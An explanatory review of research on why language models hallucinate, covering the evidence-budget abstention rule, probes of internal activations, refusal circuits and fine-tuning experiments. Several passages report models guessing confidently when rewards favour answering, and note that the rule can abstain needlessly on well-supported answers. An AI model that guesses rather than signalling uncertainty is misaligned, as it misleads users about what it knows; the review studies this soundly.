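The theory compares the model's probabilities with a reference distribution P, which gives the probability each answer should have. The model's probabilities may change when the same passages appear in a different order, so Chlon and colleagues calculate the KL divergence from P to the model's distribution for each order. The evidence budget is the average of these divergences.

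The derivation of its minimum has two steps. The first replaces the separate distributions with their average. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence from P to the average distribution is never larger than the average of the separate divergences. Suppose the right answer is certainly "yes", and a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% with the passages in one order and 10% in another. The divergences are 0.11 and 2.30 nats, which average 1.20. The average distribution gives "yes" a probability of 50%, and its divergence is 0.69 nats.

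The second step groups all possible answers into two outcomes, such as correct and incorrect. Merging outcomes can hide differences between two distributions but can't create new ones, so the divergence again stays the same or falls. This is an example of the data-processing inequality. If the correct outcome has probability p under the reference and q under the averaged model, the two steps give

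evidence budget ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For p = 0.95 and q = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.95 × ln 95 + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.99), which is 4.33 − 0.15, or about 4.2 nats. The table gives the minimum for other starting probabilities.

| Model's probability for the correct answer | Minimum budget for a 95% target |
|---|---|
| 1/365 (a random birthday) | 5.4 nats (7.8 bits) |
| 1% | 4.2 nats (6.0 bits) |
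| 10% | 2.0 nats (2.9 bits) |
| 30% | 1.0 nats (1.4 bits) |
| 50% | 0.5 nats (0.7 bits) |

The birthday figure is slightly below the 8.5 bits needed to specify a date exactly, because the target allows a 5% chance of error.

Both steps are standard results in information theory, and Chlon and colleagues cite them as such in their proof. The bound is therefore sound, but it applies to any system that assigns probabilities, so it adds nothing new about how language models work. It also gives only a necessary condition. A passage could contain far more than 4.2 nats of information and still leave the model wrong, because the information concerns something else or the model misreads it.

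### When the rule says to answer

Chlon and colleagues turn the bound into a rule for answering or abstaining. They take the lowest probability that the model gives the correct outcome in any order, and use the formula above to calculate the budget needed to reach a target such as 95%. The information sufficiency ratio is

measured evidence budget ÷ required evidence budget.

If the ratio of the measured budget to the requirement is at least 1, the system answers. Otherwise it abstains or looks for more evidence. In the paper's example, the measured budget is 2.0 nats. If the lowest probability is 10%, the requirement is 1.994 nats and the system answers. If it is 2%, the requirement is 3.519 nats, the ratio falls to 0.57, and the system abstains.

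Using the lowest probability makes the system more cautious when order matters. Suppose a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 90% in five orders and 10% in a sixth. The sixth order sets the requirement at 1.99 nats. The average budget, measured against the correct answer, is only 0.47 nats, so the system abstains.

### Does the order of the evidence matter?

The first of Chlon and colleagues' three experiments measured how much a model's judgement depends on the order of its evidence. They used 3,059 yes-or-no items, each with 3 to 60 short passages, and tested two small models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on each item with its passages in 16 different orders.

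Their theory predicts how quickly the effect can grow. It assumes that moving a passage from position r to position r + 1 changes the log-odds of an answer by at most C/r, so moves near the start of the prompt can matter most. Moving one passage through all n positions can therefore change the log-odds by at most C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which grows roughly as C ln n. In both models, the average deviation from the mean judgement rose roughly in proportion to ln n, with slopes of 0.377 for Qwen and 0.147 for Llama.

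The appendix lists these slopes as changes in probability, which can't be right for Qwen. A slope of 0.377 would raise the average deviation by 1.13 between 3 and 60 passages, but the average deviation of a probability from its mean can't exceed 0.5. The figure may be in log-odds, since two larger models had log-odds slopes of 0.18 and 0.24.

For three stronger models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, the slopes in probability were between 0.0035 and 0.0082. At those rates, going from 3 to 60 passages increases the average deviation by only 1 to 2.5 percentage points. Evidence order is therefore a much weaker explanation for stronger models' errors on this kind of task.

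Averaging a model's probabilities over the 16 orders also reduced its loss on a fixed answer by 0.104 nats for Qwen and 0.010 nats for Llama. The convexity used in the bound guarantees some reduction, so only the size is informative. The fixed answer was the one the model preferred in the original order, which was not necessarily correct.

### Does more supporting evidence reduce hallucination?

The second experiment tests the missing-evidence explanation most directly. Chlon and colleagues kept each prompt at four passages and randomly varied how many of them supported the answer, from zero to three. Prompt length therefore could not explain any difference in the results.

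With three supporting passages instead of none, the share of questions the model answered rose by 37.5 percentage points, its accuracy rose by 45.6 points, and hallucination fell by 17.6 points. The amount of support in each prompt was random, so this is good evidence that supporting passages reduce hallucination in such tasks. It doesn't show that missing evidence causes most hallucinations, and a model with no supporting passages could have avoided hallucinating by abstaining.

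The September 2025 version of the paper reports that the evidence budget increased by 0.375 nats with each supporting passage, while the ICML version reports that it decreased by the same amount. The budget's definition implies a decrease. In these experiments, the reference distribution comes from the known correct answers, so the budget is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Better evidence raises q and so lowers the budget.

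The name "evidence budget" is therefore misleading here, since the figure measures how far the model still is from the correct answer, not how much evidence it has. This also explains most of the reported link between the budget and hallucination, in which hallucinations fall by 12.7 percentage points for each nat the budget decreases. A model that gives the correct answer a higher probability will make fewer errors.

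### The held-out audit

In the third experiment, Chlon and colleagues applied the rule to 528 new items, using a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that they had fine-tuned on similar questions. They set the threshold at 1 in advance, as the theory specifies, and showed the model each item in six orders.

The reported hallucination rate is 0.0–0.7%, which matches the 95% confidence interval for no hallucinations in 528 items. The system abstained on 24.1% of items (confidence interval 20.6–27.9%). It chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 96.2% of items, as judged by the known answers.

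Yet only 80.5% of the answers it gave were correct. It answered about 401 items, so roughly 78 answers were wrong by the ordinary measure of accuracy. The hallucination rate is still near zero because Chlon and colleagues count a hallucination only when an answer fails the yes-or-no check, and they note that this measure and accuracy need not agree.

The audit also used the correct answers to calculate the budget, so the rule relied on information that a deployed system would usually lack. With those answers, a developer could make the system abstain whenever its preferred answer was wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that a system can recognise its own errors.

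For real use, Chlon and colleagues propose replacing the correct answers with a verifier, such as a database that supplies the right yes-or-no answer or a set of tests that checks code a model has written. Tests are more promising because the system still needs a model to write the code, whereas a database that already contains the answer leaves little need for the model's judgement. When a second language model acts as the verifier, the guarantee is only as good as that model's calibration.

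### A smaller budget and a rule that wants a larger one

Under the rule, the model answers when the measured budget is large relative to the requirement. Supporting evidence reduces the measured budget, but it also lowers the requirement, so the model can still answer up to a point. The table applies the published formulas to a case where the correct answer is known, every order gives the same probability, and the target is 95%.

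| Probability of the correct answer | Measured budget (nats) | Required budget (nats) | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 4.18 | 1.10 | answer |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.99 | 1.15 | answer |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.49 | 1.40 | answer |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 6.3 | answer |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 | abstain |

As the evidence improves from 1% to 90%, the requirement falls faster than the measured budget, so the ratio rises as intended. But the ratio is above 1 throughout this range, so the system would answer even when the model is almost certain to be wrong. It would also abstain when the model is 99% likely to be right. Setting the requirement to zero once the model has passed its target would easily fix the unnecessary abstention. The wrong answers are a more serious problem, because the system would never abstain at these probabilities if the model were consistently wrong in every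 order.

The near-zero hallucination rate in the audit is hard to reconcile with these formulas, unless the model's errors almost always varied with the order of the evidence. Chlon and colleagues' table of example decisions doesn't match the definition either. The budget in the table rises from 0.83 nats when the model gives the correct answer no probability to 2.95 nats when the model gives it 100%. The definition would make the budget zero at 100%, so the table's figures must come from a different calculation.

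A budget that measured how much the evidence changed the model's probabilities would fit the rule better. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 1% before it sees any passages and 95% afterwards. The divergence between the two distributions is 4.2 nats, which is the amount required, and weaker evidence would produce a smaller figure. This measure could be computed without knowing the correct answer, but a misleading passage that raised the probability of a false answer from 1% to 95% would score just as well.

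## Whether internal signals separate a model's false answers from its true ones

Chlon and colleagues' rule needs the correct answer or a verifier, and a chatbot usually has neither when someone asks it for a birthday. To abstain on the right questions, it needs a sign of error from the model itself. The explanations differ on whether such a sign exists. Guo and Li predict that if memory is limited and the model uses it optimally, some false claims get exactly the same score as facts, so no method that uses only the score can tell them apart. If the model stored the fact but fails to recall it, or has learned that guessing is rewarded, its internal activity may still differ between true and false answers.

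### Probes and semantic entropy

At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from these numbers. To build one for correctness, researchers collect a model's answers to many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and record the activations at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

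Suppose a probe reads two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.1. The sum is (0.8 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) − 0.1 = 1.0, which the logistic function turns into an estimated 73% chance that the answer is right. Researchers test the probe on new questions because a probe with thousands of weights could fit the original labels by accident.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much several sampled answers to one question disagree in meaning. It uses only the model's outputs. Suppose seven of ten answers name the Boardwalk as the venue of Oasis's first gig, two name a second club and one names a third. Grouped by meaning, these answers have an entropy of 1.16 bits, compared with zero if all ten agreed and 3.3 bits if all ten differed. The measure would flag the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but not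 a false answer that a model repeats every time.

Researchers usually report how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones as an AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A random signal gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

### Reading correctness from the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten sets of questions and tasks. They found that probes work best on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier researchers had usually read the last token of the full response or of the prompt.

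The table compares probes with the best output-based score, such as the probabilities of the answer's tokens or the model's judgment of whether its answer is true. WinoBias is a set of sentences that tests for gender bias. All figures are AUROCs.

| Model and question set | Best output score | Probe at end of question | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
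| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, WinoBias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The probe on the answer did best in every row, so the activations contain information about errors that the output scores don't capture. But for both models, its advantage was smallest on trivia, the set closest to arbitrary facts. On trivia, a probe on the question alone did about as well as the best output score, so part of the signal reflects whether the model can answer the question at all, not whether a particular answer is right.

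Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise the pattern across those answers from a single one. The probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84–0.90, but questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time with AUROCs of only 0.59–0.67. Because the test separated each pattern from all the others, it did not directly measure how well probes separate wrong answers from right ones, but it suggests that repeated errors, which semantic entropy misses, are also the hardest to recognise from activations.

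Probes transferred poorly to new kinds of question. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of the ten sets and tested it on another, the AUROC was usually above 0.5. But they scored a reliably wrong probe as highly as a reliably right one, and the transferred probes rarely beat the best output score. The main exceptions were transfers between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Probes trained on trivia also transferred to mathematics, but not the reverse, which Orgad and colleagues could not explain. A developer would therefore have to test a probe on each kind of question a product receives.

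### Right answers that a model never gives

A probe might detect a wrong answer because the model is uncertain, even if the model has not stored the right one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher. The model has hidden knowledge if a probe ranks more pairs correctly than any score computed from the model's outputs.

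One test question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's six candidate answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Scoring answers by the model's probability of generating them ranked the right answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and a probe of the model's internal signals did so in all eight.

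The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the true answer if it was missing. On average, the knowledge score based on the probe was 40% higher than the one based on the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so output scores miss much more knowledge in some models than in others.

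For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This supports the view that models store facts they fail to recall. However, the probe scores answers that are already written out, so the model may only be recognising the true one, as in a multiple-choice test. For example, it may recognise the name of a book's author that it couldn't have recalled from the book alone.

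Probes also missed many correct answers. The models' default answers were correct 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, so for about a fifth of all questions, the model produced a correct answer that the probe did not select. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed some of these.

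### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Some models already answer or decline based on an internal signal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated the model's computation with 30 million features, units that often respond to a single recognisable concept, and mapped how the features strengthen or suppress one another.

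Outside the chat format, the model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When the same question came from a user in the chat format, it replied with an apology that it could find no record of such a sports figure. In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress this group, and the model answers "Basketball".

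Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the features directly. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes produced uncertain replies such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the model lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The model declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less familiar name and one of the study's authors.

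A memory calculation suggests why such misfires might be common. Suppose users ask about 2,000 people and the training text gives birthdays for 1,000 of them. Recording which 1,000 people these are takes about 2,000 bits, while storing their birthdays takes about 8,500 bits. A model with too little memory for the dates could still reliably record whose birthdays were in the training text.

The evidence for the circuit is limited. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to make large changes to the features to affect the answers, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

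An earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), found similar features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a small number of active features. One feature responded to known names, including the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown ones, including the invented "Turquoise Submarine". Strengthening the second feature made the smaller Gemma model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown people, films, cities and songs. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

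Ferrando and colleagues found these features in base models, and the same features affected refusals in the chat versions. Post-training therefore seems to have reused a signal from pretraining. This fits the calibration account, in which abstention depends on what developers reward after pretraining.

A model can recognize a name and still give a wrong answer, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors directly. The best one they found in an earlier Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. It also responded to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

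These signals can also reflect something other than knowledge. According to a follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, when a model role-plays as a child, its "I don't know" signal gets stronger even for a question it can normally answer.

### False answers given with high certainty

Methods that abstain when certainty is low miss any errors a model makes with high certainty. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors by taking questions that a model consistently got right over six attempts and asking them again after one of two introductions. In one, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob answers questions from his smarter friend Alice, and the text says that guessing is better than not answering.

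Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain.

Post-training made the problem worse. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Errors from the larger Gemma 2 27B had about the same certainty as those from the 9B version, and sometimes slightly more.

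The certain errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For the base Mistral model on trivia, 28% of the questions that produced a certain error with at least one introduction did so with both, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen errors.

Limited memory can't easily explain these errors, because the model gave the right answer when the question came without the introduction. But the 10–40% figure is a share of the errors that Simhi and colleagues deliberately provoked, not of all hallucinations. The second introduction describes a student who only needs to pass, so the model may be imitating a weak student rather than failing to recall the fact. Simhi and colleagues also measured certainty only from outputs, so their results don't show whether a probe would have caught these errors.

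### How many errors are separable

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the most direct estimate of how many errors a probe can detect. They argue that activations mainly show whether a model is drawing on something it learned about the subject, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together in its training text. The same association would produce the right answer if the question were where he taught law.

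To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning that it relied on a learned link with the subject. Otherwise, they classed it as unassociated. Of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 wrong answers, 1,406 (16%) were associated. For Mistral 7B, the share was 14%.

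The table gives the AUROC of five signals for separating each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

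A probe trained on similar questions therefore seems able to separate about five-sixths of this model's errors from its correct answers. The probability of the answer separates these errors nearly as well. For the remaining sixth, that probability does no better than chance, and the best probe does only moderately better.

The proportions depend on how popular the subject is. Among the most popular subjects, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up 29% of the errors in that group. Among the least popular, they made up about 1%. The proportions also depend on where Cheang and colleagues set the cutoff, since a lower one would class more errors as associated.

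Training a model to abstain ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. When they instead trained it to decline questions that had produced associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

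These probe results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Today's leading models store far more facts, so a smaller share of their errors may come from subjects on which they store no facts. If so, hard-to-detect errors could make up more than one-sixth of the total.

### Do probes refute the memory bound?

Probes that detect false claims are consistent with Guo and Li's theorem, which covers them too. In their definition, the procedure that scores a claim can use the claim and the model's entire memory. A probe reads activations, which are calculated from only these two things, so its output counts as a score. The only condition is that researchers train the probe on facts other than the ones they test, so that it adds no information about the tested facts.

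Suppose a model has stored 4 bits about each birthday in the toy world, but its output score uses only 2 of them. If the score accepts every true date, it also accepts about 91 false dates per person. A probe that used all 4 bits could reduce this to about 23, but no probe could do better without rejecting some true dates. A successful probe would show that the output score had discarded information, but it would not refute the bound on memory.

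The evidence from probes supports this reading. If a model's output scores made optimal use of its memory, the false claims it accepted would have the same score as the true ones, and the AUROC among accepted claims would be 0.5. On trivia, Orgad and colleagues measured 0.75 and 0.79 from outputs alone, and their probes did better. These models' output scores therefore don't have the predicted optimal form, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which predicts that form only for models that use their memory almost optimally.

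Associated errors come closest to Guo and Li's prediction that some false claims share the facts' score. The answer's probability separates these errors from correct answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 in Llama and 0.46 in Mistral. But in Guo and Li's setting, the false claims that share the facts' score are a random selection. Associated errors involve real connections, such as Obama's with Chicago, and are most common for popular subjects, about which a model should have stored the most. A misleading association therefore explains these errors better than a random collision in memory.

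To refute the bound, researchers would have to measure how many bits a model has stored about a set of facts, then find a score that makes fewer errors than that amount of memory allows. The probe studies did not measure how much their models had stored. A short list of candidates is also too easy a test. With 4 bits per birthday, a random false date has a 1-in-16 chance of matching the true date's score. An optimal probe would therefore rank the true date above five random false ones 72% of the time, even though about 23 false dates per person score as high as the true one.

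## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Language models make more errors about rare facts than about common ones, but all three kinds of explanation predict this. In the calibration account, a text with many rare facts has a high singleton rate, which indicates that its source contains many other facts that the text never states. In compression accounts, storing a rare fact lowers the training loss less than storing a common one, so a model with little memory leaves it out. In retrieval accounts, the training data states a rare fact in fewer ways, so fewer questions retrieve it.

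Early studies of rare facts could not separate these causes. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents. According to *CoLoTa* (2025), Kandpal and colleagues found a causal effect as well as a correlation, and Mallen and colleagues also found that models memorise less about rarely mentioned subjects.

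Even a causal effect of document counts doesn't identify the mechanism, although the need for much larger models appears to support compression. Adding documents about a fact makes the fact less likely to be missing from the text, more worth storing and easier to recall. Kandpal and colleagues also found that giving the model retrieved documents made accuracy depend less on the training text, but all three accounts predict that. These studies are now mainly of historical interest, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent despite scaling and still poorly characterised.

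### What each explanation predicts

A more informative experiment changes something that matters to only one account. The table compares seven such changes, all of which researchers have tested at least in part. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the penalty by training the same base model with two different rewards.

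| Change | Calibration | Compression | Retrieval | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters, same data | No help with facts the text omits | Fewer errors about facts in the text | More facts stored, but recall can still fail | Yes: larger models learned rarer facts in Pan and colleagues' experiment |
| More repetitions, same model size | Fewer errors if the source has fewer unseen facts | Fewer errors about repeated facts, perhaps more about others | Easier recall of repeated facts | Yes: Miao and Kearns found fewer errors at lower singleton rates, but late repetition helped only some models |
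| More rules, same number of facts | No change | More errors about arbitrary facts when memory is short | No change | Yes: false positives generally rose in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, least in larger models |
| Larger penalty for errors | More abstention, fewer false answers | Fewer false answers, at the cost of some right ones | More abstention, even on stored facts | Yes: Kang and colleagues found that abstentions replaced guesses |
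| Supplied document | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | Yes: three supporting passages cut hallucination by 17.6 points in Chlon and colleagues' trial |
| Rephrased or reversed question | No change for facts in the text | No change | More errors | Yes: Calderon and colleagues found that reversal hurt recall, but found no significant effect of wording |
| More thinking | No help with facts the text omits | No gain beyond what memory holds | Recovers stored facts | Yes: it recovered 40–65% of encoded facts in reasoning models, and far fewer others |

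Changing the number of rules tests the compression explanation well, because neither of the other explanations predicts an effect. Reversing a question tests the retrieval explanation well for the same reason. Supplying a document is a useful remedy, but it is a poor test because all three explanations predict that it will work.

The first change is hard to test on released models because larger models may also be trained on more text. The largest Gemma 3 model encoded far more of WikiProfile's facts than the smallest, but it was also trained on 14 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for the smallest, according to Google's technical report. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by training models of different sizes on the same biographies.

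If thinking mainly helps a model recall stored facts, it should help little when there is no stored fact to recall. *HalluWorld* (2026) allows a comparison because its questions are about artificial worlds, which a model can't remember from pretraining. In its grid world, GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases both without reasoning and with a high reasoning budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% with the largest budget, and from 19.7% to 27.1% on questions about causes. These results fit the recall view, though the tasks also differ from factual questions in other ways.

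### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Developers have long suspected that fine-tuning a model on facts it hasn't yet learned trains it to hallucinate. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a Google model now long out of date.

The researchers first tested how reliably the model could answer each question. They put the question to it with ten different sets of four worked examples, and collected its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. If none of these 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as "unknown". If all ten of the most likely answers were right, they classed it as "highly known". A fact was "maybe known" if only some of the most likely answers were right, and "weakly known" if only random samples were right.

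They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size but different composition, and tested it on other facts. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, at two points in training. The first is when it did best on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and the second is after 50 passes.

| Facts used in fine-tuning | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, early stop | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
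|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping training early avoided most of the loss of accuracy. With longer training, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from fine-tuning. For example, learning where places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

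Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give answers that its own knowledge did not support. However, a greater tendency to answer doesn't easily explain the fall from 95.6% to 55.8%, because the model was already answering those questions correctly. New facts might have displaced old ones from memory or made them harder to recall, and this experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

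Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the damage. When half the facts in the dataset were unknown, the model trained on the original labels answered 43.0% of questions correctly with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 passes. With the new labels, 61.8% of the answers it gave were correct at both points. With early stopping, it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% under the original labels.

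### What a model does when it doesn't know

Kang and colleagues argue that a model fine-tuned on unfamiliar questions has difficulty learning the individual answers, but can still lower its loss by learning what those answers usually look like. It then gives the same kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions. In one experiment with Llama 2 7B, the right answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in the fine-tuning data were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards the same split.

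Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on trivia questions, replacing some of the answers with "I don't know". When they replaced answers to unfamiliar questions, the model abstained more as questions became less familiar. When they replaced the same number of answers without regard to familiarity, its abstentions no longer depended on familiarity. Abstentions in ordinary training text are also not matched to what is unfamiliar to the model.

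They also trained the model by reinforcement learning under two scoring rules, a comparison that the open-rubric experiment in Nature did not include. Both rules gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The first also gave −3 for abstaining, which is equivalent to accuracy scoring because abstentions and errors score the same. The second gave 0 for abstaining, so answering was worthwhile only if 2p − 3(1 − p) was above zero, which requires the probability p of being right to be above 60%.

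On unfamiliar questions, the model under the first rule increasingly guessed, while the model under the second increasingly abstained. This directly supports the calibration account's claim that rewards can sustain guessing. It also suggests that the model had some usable signal of which questions it could not answer. But the experiment used one small model from 2023 and doesn't show how much of the guessing in current products comes from such rewards.

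### Why new facts damage old ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanations of why fine-tuning on new facts makes models hallucinate. If the model learns to answer without knowledge, all unknown facts should do similar harm. If new facts use up memory, the harm should grow with their number, whatever they are about. If learning a fact disturbs others stored under similar names, the harm should depend on how similar the names are.

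They first reproduced the damage in three open models, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the fine-tuning data fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they fine-tuned only on known facts.

They then taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million places that had realistic names, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by 39 points, but with random identifiers it fell by no more than 4. With names that mixed the two styles, the drop was in between.

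The difference between names and identifiers counts against a general habit of answering as the main cause. It also counts against a simple shortage of memory, but the model was probably far from full. There are about 200 countries, so a million new facts contain at most 7.6 million bits, while the model could hold about 3 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. The experiment shows that scarce memory did not cause this damage, but it does not test what happens when memory is scarce.

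A remedy called self-distillation supports the same conclusion. During fine-tuning, it penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. In the experiment with 8,000 unknown facts, this reduced the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned almost as many new facts as before. The model could hold both sets of facts, so the original loss can't have come from a lack of capacity.

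Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simple model of memory, in which each subject has a "key", a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Learning a new fact changes the scores of answers about an old subject in proportion to the overlap between their keys. After M new facts, the expected damage increases with

S = M × (average squared overlap).

The formula correctly ranks the four kinds of name that Kaplan and colleagues tested with 10,000 facts each. It works less well across different numbers of facts if the overlap is the similarity they measured between new names and real cities. Random identifiers averaged 0.45 on that measure, where identical directions score 1. A million identifiers therefore give an S of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places give at most 10,000. Yet the identifiers caused a drop of at most 4 points, and the name-like places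 caused a drop of 10.3. The relevant overlap must be narrower than the measured similarity, part of which may be common to all names. The researchers present their model as qualitative.

Interference does not fully match any of the three main accounts, but it is closest to retrieval if the old fact survives and is only harder to retrieve, which Kaplan and colleagues think may happen in some cases. Asking the model to complete each old fact in its original context, before and after fine-tuning, would help show whether the fact survives. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

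### When facts and false answers appear in training

Fine-tuning experiments start from models whose training text is largely unknown. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies. Their standard model had 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent tokens, and learned from biographies of 64,000 people. They tested it on each person with sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

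The model learned in three phases. It first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its loss then plateaued for a time nearly proportional to the number of people. During the plateau, it developed the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the point where the model predicts a detail. It learned which details belonged to which person only after the plateau. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns from a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

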